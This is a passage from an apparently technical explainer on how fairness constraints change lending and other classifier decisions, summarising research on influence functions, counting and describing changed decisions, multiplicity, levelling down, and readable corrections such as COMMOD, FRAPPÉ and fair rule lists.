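Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimated influences with the results of retraining. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, which discourages large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Estimates were also worse for deeper networks. They are generally accurate for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. Pradhan and colleagues found the same difference between model types with Gopher, whose estimates for a neural network on the census data greatly understated the effect of removing a group.

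Influence scores can also depend on chance in training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three popular methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. Naming the loan most responsible for Robin's refusal explains very little if the answer depends on that order.

The assumption that the penalty splits into one term per example causes errors specific to fairness. The relaxed penalty splits only if the developer knows which group is ahead. Wang and colleagues note that one training step can change which group is ahead, which also reverses the sign of every loan's effect through the constraint. A reversal is most likely when the gap is nearly closed, which is what the constraint is meant to achieve. Other measures, such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates, don't split at all. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution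 with Non-Decomposable Loss*, offer a method for such objectives. Its estimates came close to the results of retraining in survival analysis, network analysis and search ranking, but they did not test it on a fairness penalty.

A strict limit on the gap creates a further difficulty, because a standard influence function doesn't account for two effects of removing a loan. Suppose a lender permits a gap of ten points and the model is exactly at the limit. If removing a loan would ordinarily widen the gap to 10.2 points, the retrained model has to adjust in some other way to stay within the limit. The loan may also have been part of the data used to measure the gap, so removing it can change the measured gap.

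In *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning*, Wang, Rockafellar and Ban (2026) estimate how removing a training example changes the error of a model trained under a constraint. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while limiting how far any group's error could exceed the average, then removed 100 influential images one at a time. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the changes in error measured by retraining. A method that replaced the limit with a penalty reached about 0.62 after tuning, and the standard method did not converge reliably. The comparison used a single test image, and the groups were collections of digits, so the result may not apply to loans.

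Retraining is still the best check. A lender can use influence estimates to shortlist loans or groups, then retrain without each one in turn, keeping the constraint in place and using several random seeds. Kim and colleagues found this feasible for the small networks common with tabular data, where one retraining took less than a second on average. On a dataset of student records, four influence-function methods took from about one hour to 70 hours per person.

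## Finding whose decisions change

A lender can find out whose decisions a fairness constraint changed by running the baseline and constrained models on the same applicants and listing everyone for whom the two decisions differ. This doesn't require looking inside either model, so it works for any kind, including a vendor's model that the lender can only query. The list is complete, but it explains little until someone sorts it and describes the people on it.

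### Counting changes by group and direction

Suppose Robin's lender runs both models on 1,000 recent applicants whose records it did not use in training.

| | Approved by both | Lost approval | Gained approval | Refused by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 260 | 40 | 15 | 185 | 500 |
| Women | 230 | 10 | 35 | 225 | 500 |

The baseline model approves loans for 60% of men and 48% of women. The constrained model approves 55% and 53%, so the gap falls from twelve points to two. The two models differ on 100 decisions. Under the constrained model, 40 men lost a loan and 15 gained one, while 35 women gained a loan and 10 lost one. The approval rates reflect only the net change, which is 25 fewer loans for men and 25 more for women. The 25 changes that favored men over women worked against parity, and another 25 changes offset them. Separate thresholds for men and women could have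 produced the same approval rates with 50 changes.

The lender's choice of correction causes the wrong-way changes. Reducing the credit for job tenure lowers the scores of women who have held their jobs for a long time and raises those of men who have just changed jobs. Other group-blind corrections also tend to reorder people within a group. A developer who wants fewer changes can set a separate threshold for each group, where the law allows, or limit the changes during training, as the COMMOD method does.

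### Describing the people affected

A shallow decision tree can turn the list into a few readable rules. The lender labels each applicant "lost", "gained" or "unchanged" and trains the tree to predict the label from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant's features. Each branch that ends in "lost" or "gained" is a rule describing some of the people affected.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents DeltaXplainer, a general version of this method for comparing any two models. It labels each case by whether the models agree, fits a decision tree to those labels, and keeps the branches that predict disagreement as rules. It then merges conditions on the same feature, so "tenure above five" and "tenure below nine" become one interval. The rules never overlap, because each case falls into exactly one branch. However, the labels don't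 record the direction of a change, so a lender explaining a constraint needs the three labels above.

For Robin's lender, the exact rule follows from the weights. The constraint takes 1.2 points off an applicant's score for each year of tenure above six. An applicant therefore loses an approval if tenure is above six years and the baseline score is at least 60 but below

60 + 1.2 × (tenure − 6)

Robin has eleven years in the job, so the upper limit is 66, and Robin's baseline score of 62 falls below it. A tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate this sloping limit in steps. One branch might cover applicants with more than 8.5 years in the job and a baseline score from 60 to 63, all of whom lost an approval. But it would miss an applicant with seven years and a baseline score of 61, who also lost one.

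The lender should report two figures for each rule. Precision is the share of people fitting the rule whose decision changed as described, and recall is the share of all such changes that the rule covers. If 24 people fit the branch above and all of them are among the 50 who lost an approval, its precision is 100% and its recall is 48%. The tree's overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a tree that predicted "unchanged" for everyone would be 90% accurate.

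Even an accurate rule describes who lost out without explaining why. For example, the rule that covers Robin doesn't include sex, although the lender changed the model because of the gap between the sexes.

### Comparing with outcomes instead of the baseline

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, used decision trees to describe the people affected by seven fairness methods. They tested the methods on synthetic recruitment records, census income records and a bank's marketing records. They report that every method harms some people "solely on account of mitigation efforts".

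The experiment can't support this claim because it compares the constrained model's predictions with the true outcomes instead of with the baseline's predictions. It counts a person as harmed if their recorded outcome is favourable and the constrained model predicts an unfavourable one. That is a false negative, and the baseline may have made the same mistake.

The share of people whose treatment supposedly didn't change is therefore just the constrained model's accuracy. For one method on the census data, both figures are 80.8%. The baseline's accuracy on the same data was 84.3%, so this test would count 15.7% of people as treated differently even with no fairness method applied.

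The trees also missed most of the people they were meant to describe. In 14 of the 21 combinations of method and dataset, the tree identified fewer than 1% of the people whose predictions were better than their true outcomes. For people whose predictions were worse, the best tree identified 33.9%. One of its rules describes applicants who speak no foreign language, have a bachelor's grade between 55 and 68, play rugby and applied to a particular company.

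Nizhnichenkov and colleagues call these figures precision, but they appear to be recall. Their average, weighted by group size, equals the tree's overall accuracy, which is always true of recall but not generally of precision. The researchers could easily have fixed the design by using the baseline's predictions, which they already had, in place of the true outcomes.

### Five questions about a constrained model

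Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, make the comparison with the baseline. Their framework, FRAME, consists of five questions:

- **Impact size:** what share of decisions changed?
- **Change direction:** how many changes in each group were for the better, and how many for the worse?
- **Decision rates:** what are the new approval rates or, for equalized odds, the new error rates?
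- **Affected subpopulations:** what kinds of people got a different decision?
- **Neglected subpopulations:** in which parts of the population does a gap remain?

They applied FRAME to five datasets: American census incomes, occupations from the Dutch census, the COMPAS criminal records, a bank's marketing records, and credit card defaults. The baseline was a neural network. For demographic parity they tested five methods: re-encoding the data to hide the protected attribute, adversarial debiasing, Agarwal and colleagues' game-based method, separate thresholds for each group, and reject option classification, which reverses low-confidence decisions. Three of the five also have versions for equalized odds.

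The researchers tuned the methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness, but the results matched only roughly. On the American census data, the game was 77.0% accurate and adversarial debiasing was 83.2% accurate. On COMPAS, the figures were 62.1% and 73.1%.

On every dataset, of the people whose decisions changed under at least one method, less than 9% had them changed under every method. For demographic parity on the credit data, the figure was below 2%. This was almost unavoidable because the reject option changed only 0.4% of decisions there, while the game changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if the methods had agreed as far as possible. On the American census data, the overlap could have been as high as 45%, so the low figure there is better evidence that the methods affect different people. Still, a single erratic method can lower the overlap, because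 it counts only people whose decisions changed under every method.

The methods also reached parity at very different approval rates. The table shows the percentage of each group that received a favourable prediction, meaning high income in the census data and no reoffending in COMPAS.

| | Census, men | Census, women | COMPAS, White | COMPAS, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.9 | 8.8 | 74.3 | 39.7 |
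| Re-encoded data | 17.4 | 17.9 | 54.5 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5 | 14.1 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| Reject option | 9.3 | 8.8 | 41.9 | 39.7 |

On the census data, re-encoding doubled women's rate of favourable predictions, while the reject option left women's rate unchanged and cut men's by two thirds. The final gaps between men's and women's rates were nearly the same, but re-encoding selected almost twice as many people as the reject option. That difference would matter to an employer with a fixed number of jobs to fill.

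Some changes did not help parity. On the census data, men who gained a favourable prediction and women who lost one accounted for over 37% of the game's changes and 15% of re-encoding's. Krco and colleagues suggest that such changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate. This explanation fits the game poorly, since its accuracy was more than seven points below the baseline's.

The researchers looked for combinations of features that best separated the people affected by one method from those affected by another. Among women in the census data, the combination of marital status, family relationship and education best separated those affected by re-encoding from those affected by adversarial debiasing. Among men, country of origin and capital gains best separated those affected by re-encoding from those affected by the reject option. But different features separated the groups best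 when the researchers retrained the models, so the lender has to produce a new description after every retraining.

Answering the last question revealed a gap between the sexes that doesn't show in the overall figures. Across the census data as a whole, the lower of the two sexes' approval rates was more than 90% of the higher under every method. Among people under 26, it was less than 50% of the higher under every method except the reject option, where it was slightly above that.

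### Different runs change different people

Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times and compared the results with the same baseline. In each cell below, the first number is the average percentage of decisions that changed in a run, and the second is the percentage that changed in all ten runs.

| | Adversarial debiasing | Re-encoded data | Agarwal's game | Reject option | Group thresholds |
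|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 11.6 / 4.2 | 11.7 / 2.4 | 18.9 / 0.1 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| Bank marketing | 8.2 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 7.3 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 3.8 / 2.7 |
| COMPAS | 16.5 / 1.5 | 24.5 / 3.3 | 31.1 / 29.7 | 13.6 / 13.6 | 16.0 / 13.5 |
| Credit default | 7.4 / 3.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 18.4 / <0.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Dutch census | 20.7 / 13.0 | 25.8 / 4.6 | 27.4 / <0.1 | 47.7 / 47.7 | 18.2 / 17.3 |

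The reject option involves no randomness, so it changes the same decisions every time. Group thresholds are nearly as stable. With adversarial debiasing on COMPAS, a typical run changed 16.5% of decisions, but only 1.5% of decisions changed in all runs. For most of the people affected, at least one other run of the same software would have left their decision unchanged.

Two entries look doubtful. The first is the game's result on COMPAS, where 29.7% of decisions changed in every run. The game usually has almost no stable changes, probably because it draws a classifier at random for each case, and the equalized odds version of the same test gave 0.07%. The second is the reject option's 47.7% on the Dutch data, which conflicts with the paper's approval rates. Men's approval rate fell by 34.5 points and women's stayed the same, which implies that fewer than 35% of decisions changed.

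This instability is a case of multiplicity, which *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) defines as the existence of models that suit a task equally well but give different predictions for the same person. Multiplicity makes a refusal harder to justify, because the lender could have used an equally accurate model that would have approved the applicant.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a fairness constraint can increase multiplicity, even though it rules out some models. In their simplest example, one threshold applies to everyone, and only one threshold gives the highest accuracy. At that threshold, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates is 0.15. Limiting this average to 0.1 rules out that threshold, and two others then tie for the highest accuracy within the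 limit. Anyone whose score falls between those two gets a decision that depends on which one the developer happens to choose.

They also prove that accuracy and group fairness alone can't prevent such conflicts. Ten models that are each wrong about 5% of people, with the same accuracy in every group, can give conflicting decisions to as many as half of all people. This worst case occurs when no two models are wrong about the same person.

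In an experiment on predicting students' performance, Long and colleagues trained many random forests that differed only in their random seed. The baseline models mostly agreed. After a fairness intervention, predictions stayed consistent for roughly half the students, but for 20% of them the models split almost evenly. The usual charts of accuracy against fairness did not show this, because all the models scored about the same.

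Krco and colleagues trained only one baseline for each dataset, so some of the changes in the ten-run table may come from ordinary retraining, as with the feature rankings that Anderson and Visweswaran compared. A lender can separate these changes from the constraint's effect by retraining both models with, say, 20 seeds each. If 18 of the 20 constrained models and one of the 20 baselines refuse Robin, the constraint is very probably responsible. If the figures are 11 and 8, the lender should not attribute the refusal to the constraint.

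Averaging the scores of several constrained models gives the lender a more stable list of changed decisions. Long and colleagues prove that the probability of two such averages disagreeing falls exponentially as each includes more models. However, the combined model may be harder to explain by other methods.

### Whether one group's gain is the other's loss

Critics often object that fairness constraints level down, which means they reach equality by making one group worse off without helping the other. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that found this in image and text models. It tests whether the same happens with tabular data, the kind that lenders and courts mostly use.

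One study applied eight fairness methods to 44 tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The 32 tasks with a single protected attribute give 256 combinations of method and task.

| Approval rate under the constraint | Favoured group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | 19 (7%) | 164 (64%) |
| No significant change | 104 (41%) | 84 (33%) |
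| Significantly lower | 133 (52%) | 8 (3%) |

So the disadvantaged group usually gained and the favoured group often lost. Chen, Li and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, though the gains and losses don't cancel exactly. For example, post-processing for equalized odds lowered the favoured group's approval rate by 2.4 points on average and raised the disadvantaged group's by 4.4. The researchers also found that larger improvements in fairness came with larger gains for the disadvantaged group and larger losses for the favoured group. This finding adds little, because the gap in approval rates is the difference between the two groups' rates.

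The pattern also held in tasks with two protected attributes, such as race and sex. The most favoured of the four combined groups had a significantly lower approval rate in 41 of 84 cases, and the least favoured had a higher one in 57. The second most favoured group's approval rate rose about as often as it fell.

In one of the two earlier studies, Zietlow and colleagues suggest that image models level down because, under a constraint, they fit their training data almost perfectly but do worse on new data. By contrast, the tabular models that Chen, Li and colleagues studied still had an average training error of 9%, and the constraints affected new cases in much the same way as training cases. But levelling down does occur with tabular data. In FRAME's census results, the reject option cut men's rate by two thirds and left women's unchanged. The later study did not include that method among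 its eight. A lender therefore can't rely on the type of data to rule out levelling down and should check its own model's approval rates.

The researchers also tried applying their best method only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the baseline's decisions for everyone else. This avoids losses in the favoured group, but it left a significantly larger approval gap than applying the method to everyone in 16 of the 32 tasks, and a smaller gap in only one. It also raised the overall approval rate 3.3 points above the baseline, compared with 2.3 points when the method was applied to everyone. A lender can use this approach only if it can afford to approve more people and may lawfully use the protected attribute in its decisions.

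Approval doesn't always benefit an applicant, because a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one who was refused. In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 loan applicants from American credit scores recorded in 2003. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Under these assumptions, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the probability of repayment is above two thirds.

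Four of the five constraints tested left Black applicants with lower average credit scores than the unconstrained model did, and demographic parity was the worst. The fifth, equal overall error rates, gave results similar to the unconstrained model's. The size of the harm depends heavily on how repayment and default are assumed to affect credit scores. When repayment added 100 points and default took away 100, only demographic parity lowered Black applicants' scores on average, although three other constraints still did worse than no constraint. The simulation also leaves out what borrowers did with the money. A lender with repayment records can at least group the approvals gained under a constraint by estimated probability of repayment, to see how many went to people likely to default.

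### A correction that helped the wrong group

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which counting changes by group exposed a serious mistake. Many colleges buy systems that predict which students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact the others. The college usually can't alter the vendor's model, only adjust its predictions. The researchers imitated this with records from an Ontario college. They built their own model, treated it as if they had no access to its workings, and applied six corrections to its predictions for 42,138 students.

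The number of changed predictions varied widely by method. One method, which trains a separate adjustment for each group, changed 23 predictions when it corrected for age and none when it corrected for gender or residency. Another method set a threshold for each group so that about half of its members would be predicted to succeed. It changed more than 14,000 predictions for each attribute and would have referred roughly half of all students to advisers.

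A third method changed 706 predictions when it corrected for residency, all of them for international students. The model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The correction raised the international figure to 95.6% and left the domestic one unchanged. The researchers had written their version of the method to treat the smaller group, here international students, as the disadvantaged one. They did the same in their version of the reject option, which also widened the gap.

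McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success. The reject option narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6. The other method changed no predictions, because its remaining steps also relied on the assumption that the group needing help would be small. These results come from the researchers' adaptations, so the published methods might behave differently, and the exact figures may not apply to a real vendor's system.

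It is also unclear which prediction is favourable to a student. A prediction of success avoids the stigma of a warning but also means that no adviser gets in touch. After the 706 changes, the share of international students who would not complete their programmes but whom the system marked as likely to succeed rose from 56% to 77%.

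## Building the correction as a readable part of the model

A lender can keep the baseline model fixed and learn a separate correction that is simple enough to read, so it doesn't have to reconstruct afterwards what the constraint did. Begley and colleagues' correction can be a neural network, which needs attributions to explain it, but if the correction is a short weighted sum of features, the lender can read the explanation directly from the weights. The lender can also make the whole model readable and compare versions trained with and without the constraint.

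### Adding a correction to the score

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, add a function of the applicant's features to the baseline's score. Training chooses the function that minimises

average departure from the baseline's outputs + λ × fairness penalty

The first term discourages needless changes. The second can be any penalty that an in-processing method uses, and λ is the multiplier. The finished correction is group-blind.

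For some models, the correction that stays closest to the baseline also loses the least accuracy. In linear regression, the average squared error of any set of weights equals the smallest achievable error plus the average squared difference from the best model's predictions. If the baseline is that best model and has an error of 9, a correction that changes its predictions by an average squared difference of 0.5 raises the error to 9.5. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, with a suitable measure of distance from the baseline. In both cases, correcting the baseline gives the same model as training from scratch with the penalty, so the correction is the difference between that model's weights and the baseline's. For Robin's lender, that difference is minus 1.2 points for each year of tenure above six.

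The departure term doesn't involve outcomes, so a lender can calculate it on recent applicants whose loans are still running. Only the fairness penalty requires group data. When few of the census training records included sex, a model fully retrained with the penalty lost much of its accuracy, while a model corrected with FRAPPÉ kept most of it.

Ţifrea and colleagues measured how strongly the correction correlated with each feature in the census data, holding sex fixed, to find out what it had learned. Marital status and family relationship had high correlations, so this group-blind correction relied on familiar proxies for sex. Correlations are only a rough guide, because a feature with no weight can still correlate with the correction through another feature. A lender with a linear correction can report the weights instead.

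Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, replace the added correction with a blend. They keep the baseline fixed, train a simple second model, and weight the two models' scores using a formula based on the applicant's features. The blended score always lies between the two models' scores, whereas an added correction has no such limit. Readers can understand the simple model and the weighting formula, but the size of the correction depends on the difference between the two scores. If the baseline is a neural network, that difference is as hard to understand as the network.

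### Multiplying the score

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMMOD, which multiplies the baseline's log-odds by a factor that depends on the applicant's features. Log-odds are positive when the probability is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, so with a threshold of 1/2 the decision changes exactly when the factor is negative. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and a factor of 0.5 makes the model less confident without changing the decision.

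The factor is a weighted sum of a few "concepts", each of which is a weighted sum of a few features. Training balances accuracy, a penalty for moving the factor away from 1, and penalties that keep the concepts short and different from one another. It uses adversarial debiasing for fairness. The concepts have no names until someone looks at their weights and names them. They also don't expand what the factor can express, since a weighted sum of weighted sums reduces to one weight per feature.

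Multiplying can reverse the order of scores among applicants with the same tenure, which adding can't do. Suppose Robin's lender multiplies the distance between an applicant's score and the threshold of 60 by a factor that depends only on tenure, and that this factor is −0.5 for anyone with eleven years in the job. The table compares this with the additive correction, which takes six points off, for three applicants with Robin's tenure.

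| Baseline score | Six points off | Distance times −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 62 (approve) | 56 (refuse) | 59 (refuse) |
| 58 (refuse) | 52 (refuse) | 61 (approve) |
| 80 (approve) | 74 (approve) | 50 (refuse) |

With either correction, the model refuses Robin, in the first row. But the multiplier also makes it approve a slightly weaker applicant and refuse a much stronger one, because a negative factor reverses every decision it applies to. Training would tend to avoid a factor that reduces accuracy this much. Still, the rule "reverse the decision for everyone with this tenure" is hard to justify, even though it is easy to read.

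Di Gennaro and colleagues illustrate COMMOD with two concepts on the COMPAS data, where race is the protected attribute. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates rose from 0.60 to 0.78, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and 8% of predictions changed. The first concept mainly picks out older people. Predictions changed for exactly the people its features describe. The second concept involves particular drug charges, but its weights are tiny by comparison.

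These figures imply that the correction did not concentrate on borderline cases. Each change either makes a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one right. If 8% of predictions changed and accuracy fell by four points, about 6% went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. So roughly three quarters of the changed predictions had been correct, which is higher than the baseline's overall accuracy. The example doesn't give the direction of the changes. If the baseline had mostly predicted that these older defendants would not reoffend, which seems likely, the correction labelled them as future reoffenders.

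### Fewer changes, and easier ones to describe

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared COMMOD with three other group-blind methods: FRAPPÉ, adversarial debiasing and another post-processing method. They used COMPAS and a dataset on American law students, and grouped the results into bands of similar accuracy and fairness. COMMOD changed the fewest predictions in 12 of the 14 bands they report, tied for the fewest in one, and changed one percentage point more than the best method in the last. In one of the fairest bands on COMPAS, it changed 6% of predictions, while adversarial debiasing changed 16%. The bands are fairly wide, so models in the same band are not exactly matched on accuracy and fairness.

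Most of these results come from one random seed. In a check with 20 seeds, the baseline's performance and COMMOD's settings almost fully accounted for COMMOD's accuracy, its fairness and the number of predictions it changed. That is reassuring about the totals, but the check didn't cover whether each run changed the same people's predictions or produced the same concepts.

Keeping the number of changes small can also concentrate them on one group. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changes too small to reach parity, the ratio of approval rates rises most if all the changes fall on one group. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 160 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.67. Approving ten more women raises the ratio to 0.71, while refusing ten more men raises it to 0.80. The correction with the fewest changes here is therefore to refuse more men rather than approve more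 women. COMMOD also weighs accuracy, so it won't necessarily make this correction.

To test readability, the researchers trained decision trees to predict whose result each method had changed. They scored the trees by F1, which combines precision and recall, and tried depths from two to ten questions. At every depth and on both datasets, the trees predicted COMMOD's changes better than those of FRAPPÉ or adversarial debiasing. A lender could therefore describe COMMOD's changes with fewer rules. But the experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that an applicant or auditor would understand the correction better.

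### Fair rule lists

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, in which the first rule that fits a person decides the case. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) presents FairCORELS, which searches for the most accurate short list whose fairness gap stays within a set limit. It builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list when no extension could beat the best one found so far. Each rule adds a small penalty, equal to 0.1 points of accuracy in the experiments, and a list can become the new best only if it meets the fairness limit. The researchers capped the size of the search, so the resulting lists may not be the best possible.

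Two of the published lists predict high income from census data. The second limits the gap between the sexes in positive predictions.

| | No constraint | Demographic parity constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain of at least $5,119: high | Capital gain of at least $5,119: high |
| 2 | Single: low | Not in a professional occupation: low |
| 3 | Private sector and bachelor's degree: high | Private sector and over 50 hours a week: low |
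| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: high | Aged 36 to 61: high |
| 5 | Capital loss of $1,882 to $1,978: high | |
| Otherwise | Low | Low |
| Accuracy | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| Gap | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |

Anyone can trace a person through both lists. For example, a single 40-year-old professional who works 40 hours a week and has none of the listed capital gains, losses or degrees moves from "low" to "high". Marital status has also been removed.

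The third rule in the constrained list predicts a low income for private-sector employees who work long hours. This makes little sense as a prediction about earnings, but it helps to close the gap if more men than women work such hours. Long hours would then play the same role as short hair in Lipton and colleagues' hiring example. The constrained list doesn't show that this rule is a product of the constraint, so readers need to see the baseline beside it, even when the model is only five lines long.

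On COMPAS, an equalized odds constraint cut the sum of the two gaps in error rates from 0.217 to 0.048, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 59.1%. The constrained rule list predicts that a 35-year-old with ten prior offences and no juvenile record will not reoffend, and that a 50-year-old with two priors and no juvenile record will. The unconstrained list makes the opposite prediction in both cases. This is a good argument for using rule lists, though not for using this one, because a neural network could behave just as strangely without anyone noticing.

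### Comparing curves

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values to get a score. Robin's lender uses an additive model in which every curve is a straight line, and the constraint flattened the line for tenure. With more flexible curves, a lender can still plot the constrained and unconstrained versions together to see at which values of a feature its contribution to the score has changed.

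Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, impose fairness on the curves by merging intervals. Each curve is a series of steps, and the method limits how well a feature's steps can separate the protected group from the rest. The measure, called information value, is the sum over the steps of

(p − q) × log(p/q)

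where p and q are the shares of each group who fall on that step. Suppose 20% of men have short tenure, 40% medium and 40% long, while the figures for women are 40%, 40% and 20%. The information value is 0.28. Merging the short and medium steps lowers it to 0.20, as does merging medium and long, and the method prefers the merger that keeps more information about repayment. If the limit is 0.1, all three steps merge and tenure drops out of the model.

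Pangia and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit applications and on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute. The ratio in the table compares the two groups' positive predictions, and each dataset's first row is a baseline without the limit.

| Data | Limit on each feature | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | none | 0.62 | 0.830 |
| Credit | 2 | 0.77 | 0.801 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.788 |
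| Credit | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.775 |
| COMPAS | none | 0.55 | 0.732 |
| COMPAS | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.605 |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.590 |

On the credit data, a limit of 1 brought the ratio above the usual standard of 0.8. On COMPAS, no limit did, even when the model ranked people only slightly better than chance. (The paper's formula for the ratio divides numbers of positive predictions, not rates, so the figures may be misleading if the groups differ in size.)

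In the credit model, the constraint gave the curve for mortgage size fewer, wider steps. Yet mortgage size also became substantially more important to the predictions. The constraint applies to each feature separately, before the final step of training sets the features' weights, so a coarser curve can still have more influence. Requiring some curves only to rise and others only to fall also made mortgage size more important, even before the researchers imposed any fairness constraint. A lender comparing models with and without the constraint should keep such requirements the same in both, or it will attribute their effects to the constraint.

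### Explaining the procedure

A readable formula for the correction can still mislead people about its purpose. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) presents FairDream, a tool for users with no training in data science. It warns the user when a model heavily favours one group over another, then retrains the model, giving more weight to errors on the disadvantaged group. The user can ask it to narrow the gap in positive predictions, which sounds like a request for demographic parity.

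In the main example, the model predicts high income from census data and the groups are people aged 17–29 and 29–37.

| | Aged 17–29, before | After | Aged 29–37, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 12% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 3% | 20% | 4% |

FairDream nearly equalised both error rates but left a gap of 43 points in positive predictions. Souverain and Égré conclude that such methods pull each group's predictions towards its base rate. The base rates were 15% and 65%, and the younger group's predictions did move towards its base rate, but the older group's moved further away. Equalized odds describes the result better, because with these error rates it implies a gap of about 85% of the 50-point difference in base rates, which matches the 43 points observed.

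The reason is that the new weights multiply both kinds of error equally. Suppose an error on a young person counts w times as much as before. For someone with a probability q of high income, the expected loss from a positive prediction is now w × (2q − 1) lower than from a negative one. That difference is positive when q is above 1/2, whatever the value of w, so the best threshold doesn't move. The weights only push the model to fit the young people's recorded outcomes more closely, and the other group's less closely if it can't fit both. Agarwal and colleagues' method instead adds a credit for each positive prediction in the disadvantaged group, whether or not it is correct, and this does lower the threshold.

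Souverain and Égré compared FairDream with the single-model version of Agarwal and colleagues' method in 16 corrections. FairDream left the smaller gap in true positive rates in ten corrections and in false positive rates in nine, but the larger gap in positive predictions in nine. These margins are narrow, and the single-model version performed badly, with an average AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.79 for the baseline. In one case it predicted a high income for every woman.

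The age example has its own problems. Its test data contain 2,400 high earners aged 29–37, but the paper counts only 2,393 in the entire dataset. Errors on the older group fell from 487 to 338, even though an error on that group carried only an eighth of the weight of one on the younger group. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on these figures.

Souverain and Égré argue that transparency includes explaining the correction procedure, comparing it with similar procedures, and justifying the standard it actually pursues. They want developers to publish a tool's measured results alongside its stated aim. Their own formula supports this. Taken literally, it gives errors on the best-treated group a weight of zero, but they report a weight of 0.1, so the software must do something the formula leaves out.

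### What readability costs

Making only the correction readable seems to sacrifice little accuracy or fairness. On every dataset they tried, Ţifrea and colleagues found that adding a linear correction to a three-layer neural network achieved about the same combinations of error and fairness as retraining the network. Computing the full range of trade-offs on the census data took 12 minutes instead of 85. Di Gennaro and colleagues also found that more complex versions of their factor performed about as well as the linear one.

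For models that are readable throughout, the evidence is mixed. Aïvodji and colleagues compared their rule lists with a small neural network trained on re-encoded data. For demographic parity on the census data, the two performed similarly at gaps below five points, except that at an error of 21% the network had a gap of 0.4 points and the rule list 1.7. For equalized odds on COMPAS, only the rule lists achieved a small gap. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and Benson, 2022) reports a clearer loss of accuracy. Its method chooses all of a tree's questions together, by mathematical optimisation under a fairness limit. At a fixed level of disparity, the trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new data than the best complex models.

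A lender could avoid much of that loss by keeping a complex baseline and adding a readable correction. Robin would then learn exactly how the constraint changed the score, but explaining why the lender refused Robin would still depend on an attribution for the baseline.

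## Testing whether the explanations can be trusted

Robin's lender could give an auditor an explanation of its fairness constraint that is clear but wrong, either by mistake or on purpose. Researchers have built models that use sex or race but produce explanations that hide it, so an auditor needs tests that can detect such explanations.

### What a good explanation should do

A good explanation of a fairness constraint should:

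- predict which decisions the constraint changes, among applicants whose records the developer did not use to produce the explanation
- stay much the same when the developer retrains the baseline and constrained models
- add up to the disparity measured from the model's actual decisions
- help people judge the model better than they would without it

An auditor should score predictions only on the decisions that changed. In the example with 1,000 applicants, someone who predicted no changes would still be right about 90% of the constrained model's decisions.

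Retraining the model is an important test of an explanation because many fairness methods change different people's decisions on each run. If one run mostly affects long-serving employees and the next mostly affects people who have just changed jobs, describing either group explains only that run, not how the constraint generally changes decisions.

Adding up the features' shares of the change is a way to check whether an explanation has left anything out. The gap in approval rates fell from twelve points to two, so the shares should total ten points. If they total six, the explanation has left out four points of the change, but even when they total ten, the individual shares can be wrong.

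### Hiding a protected attribute from its attribution

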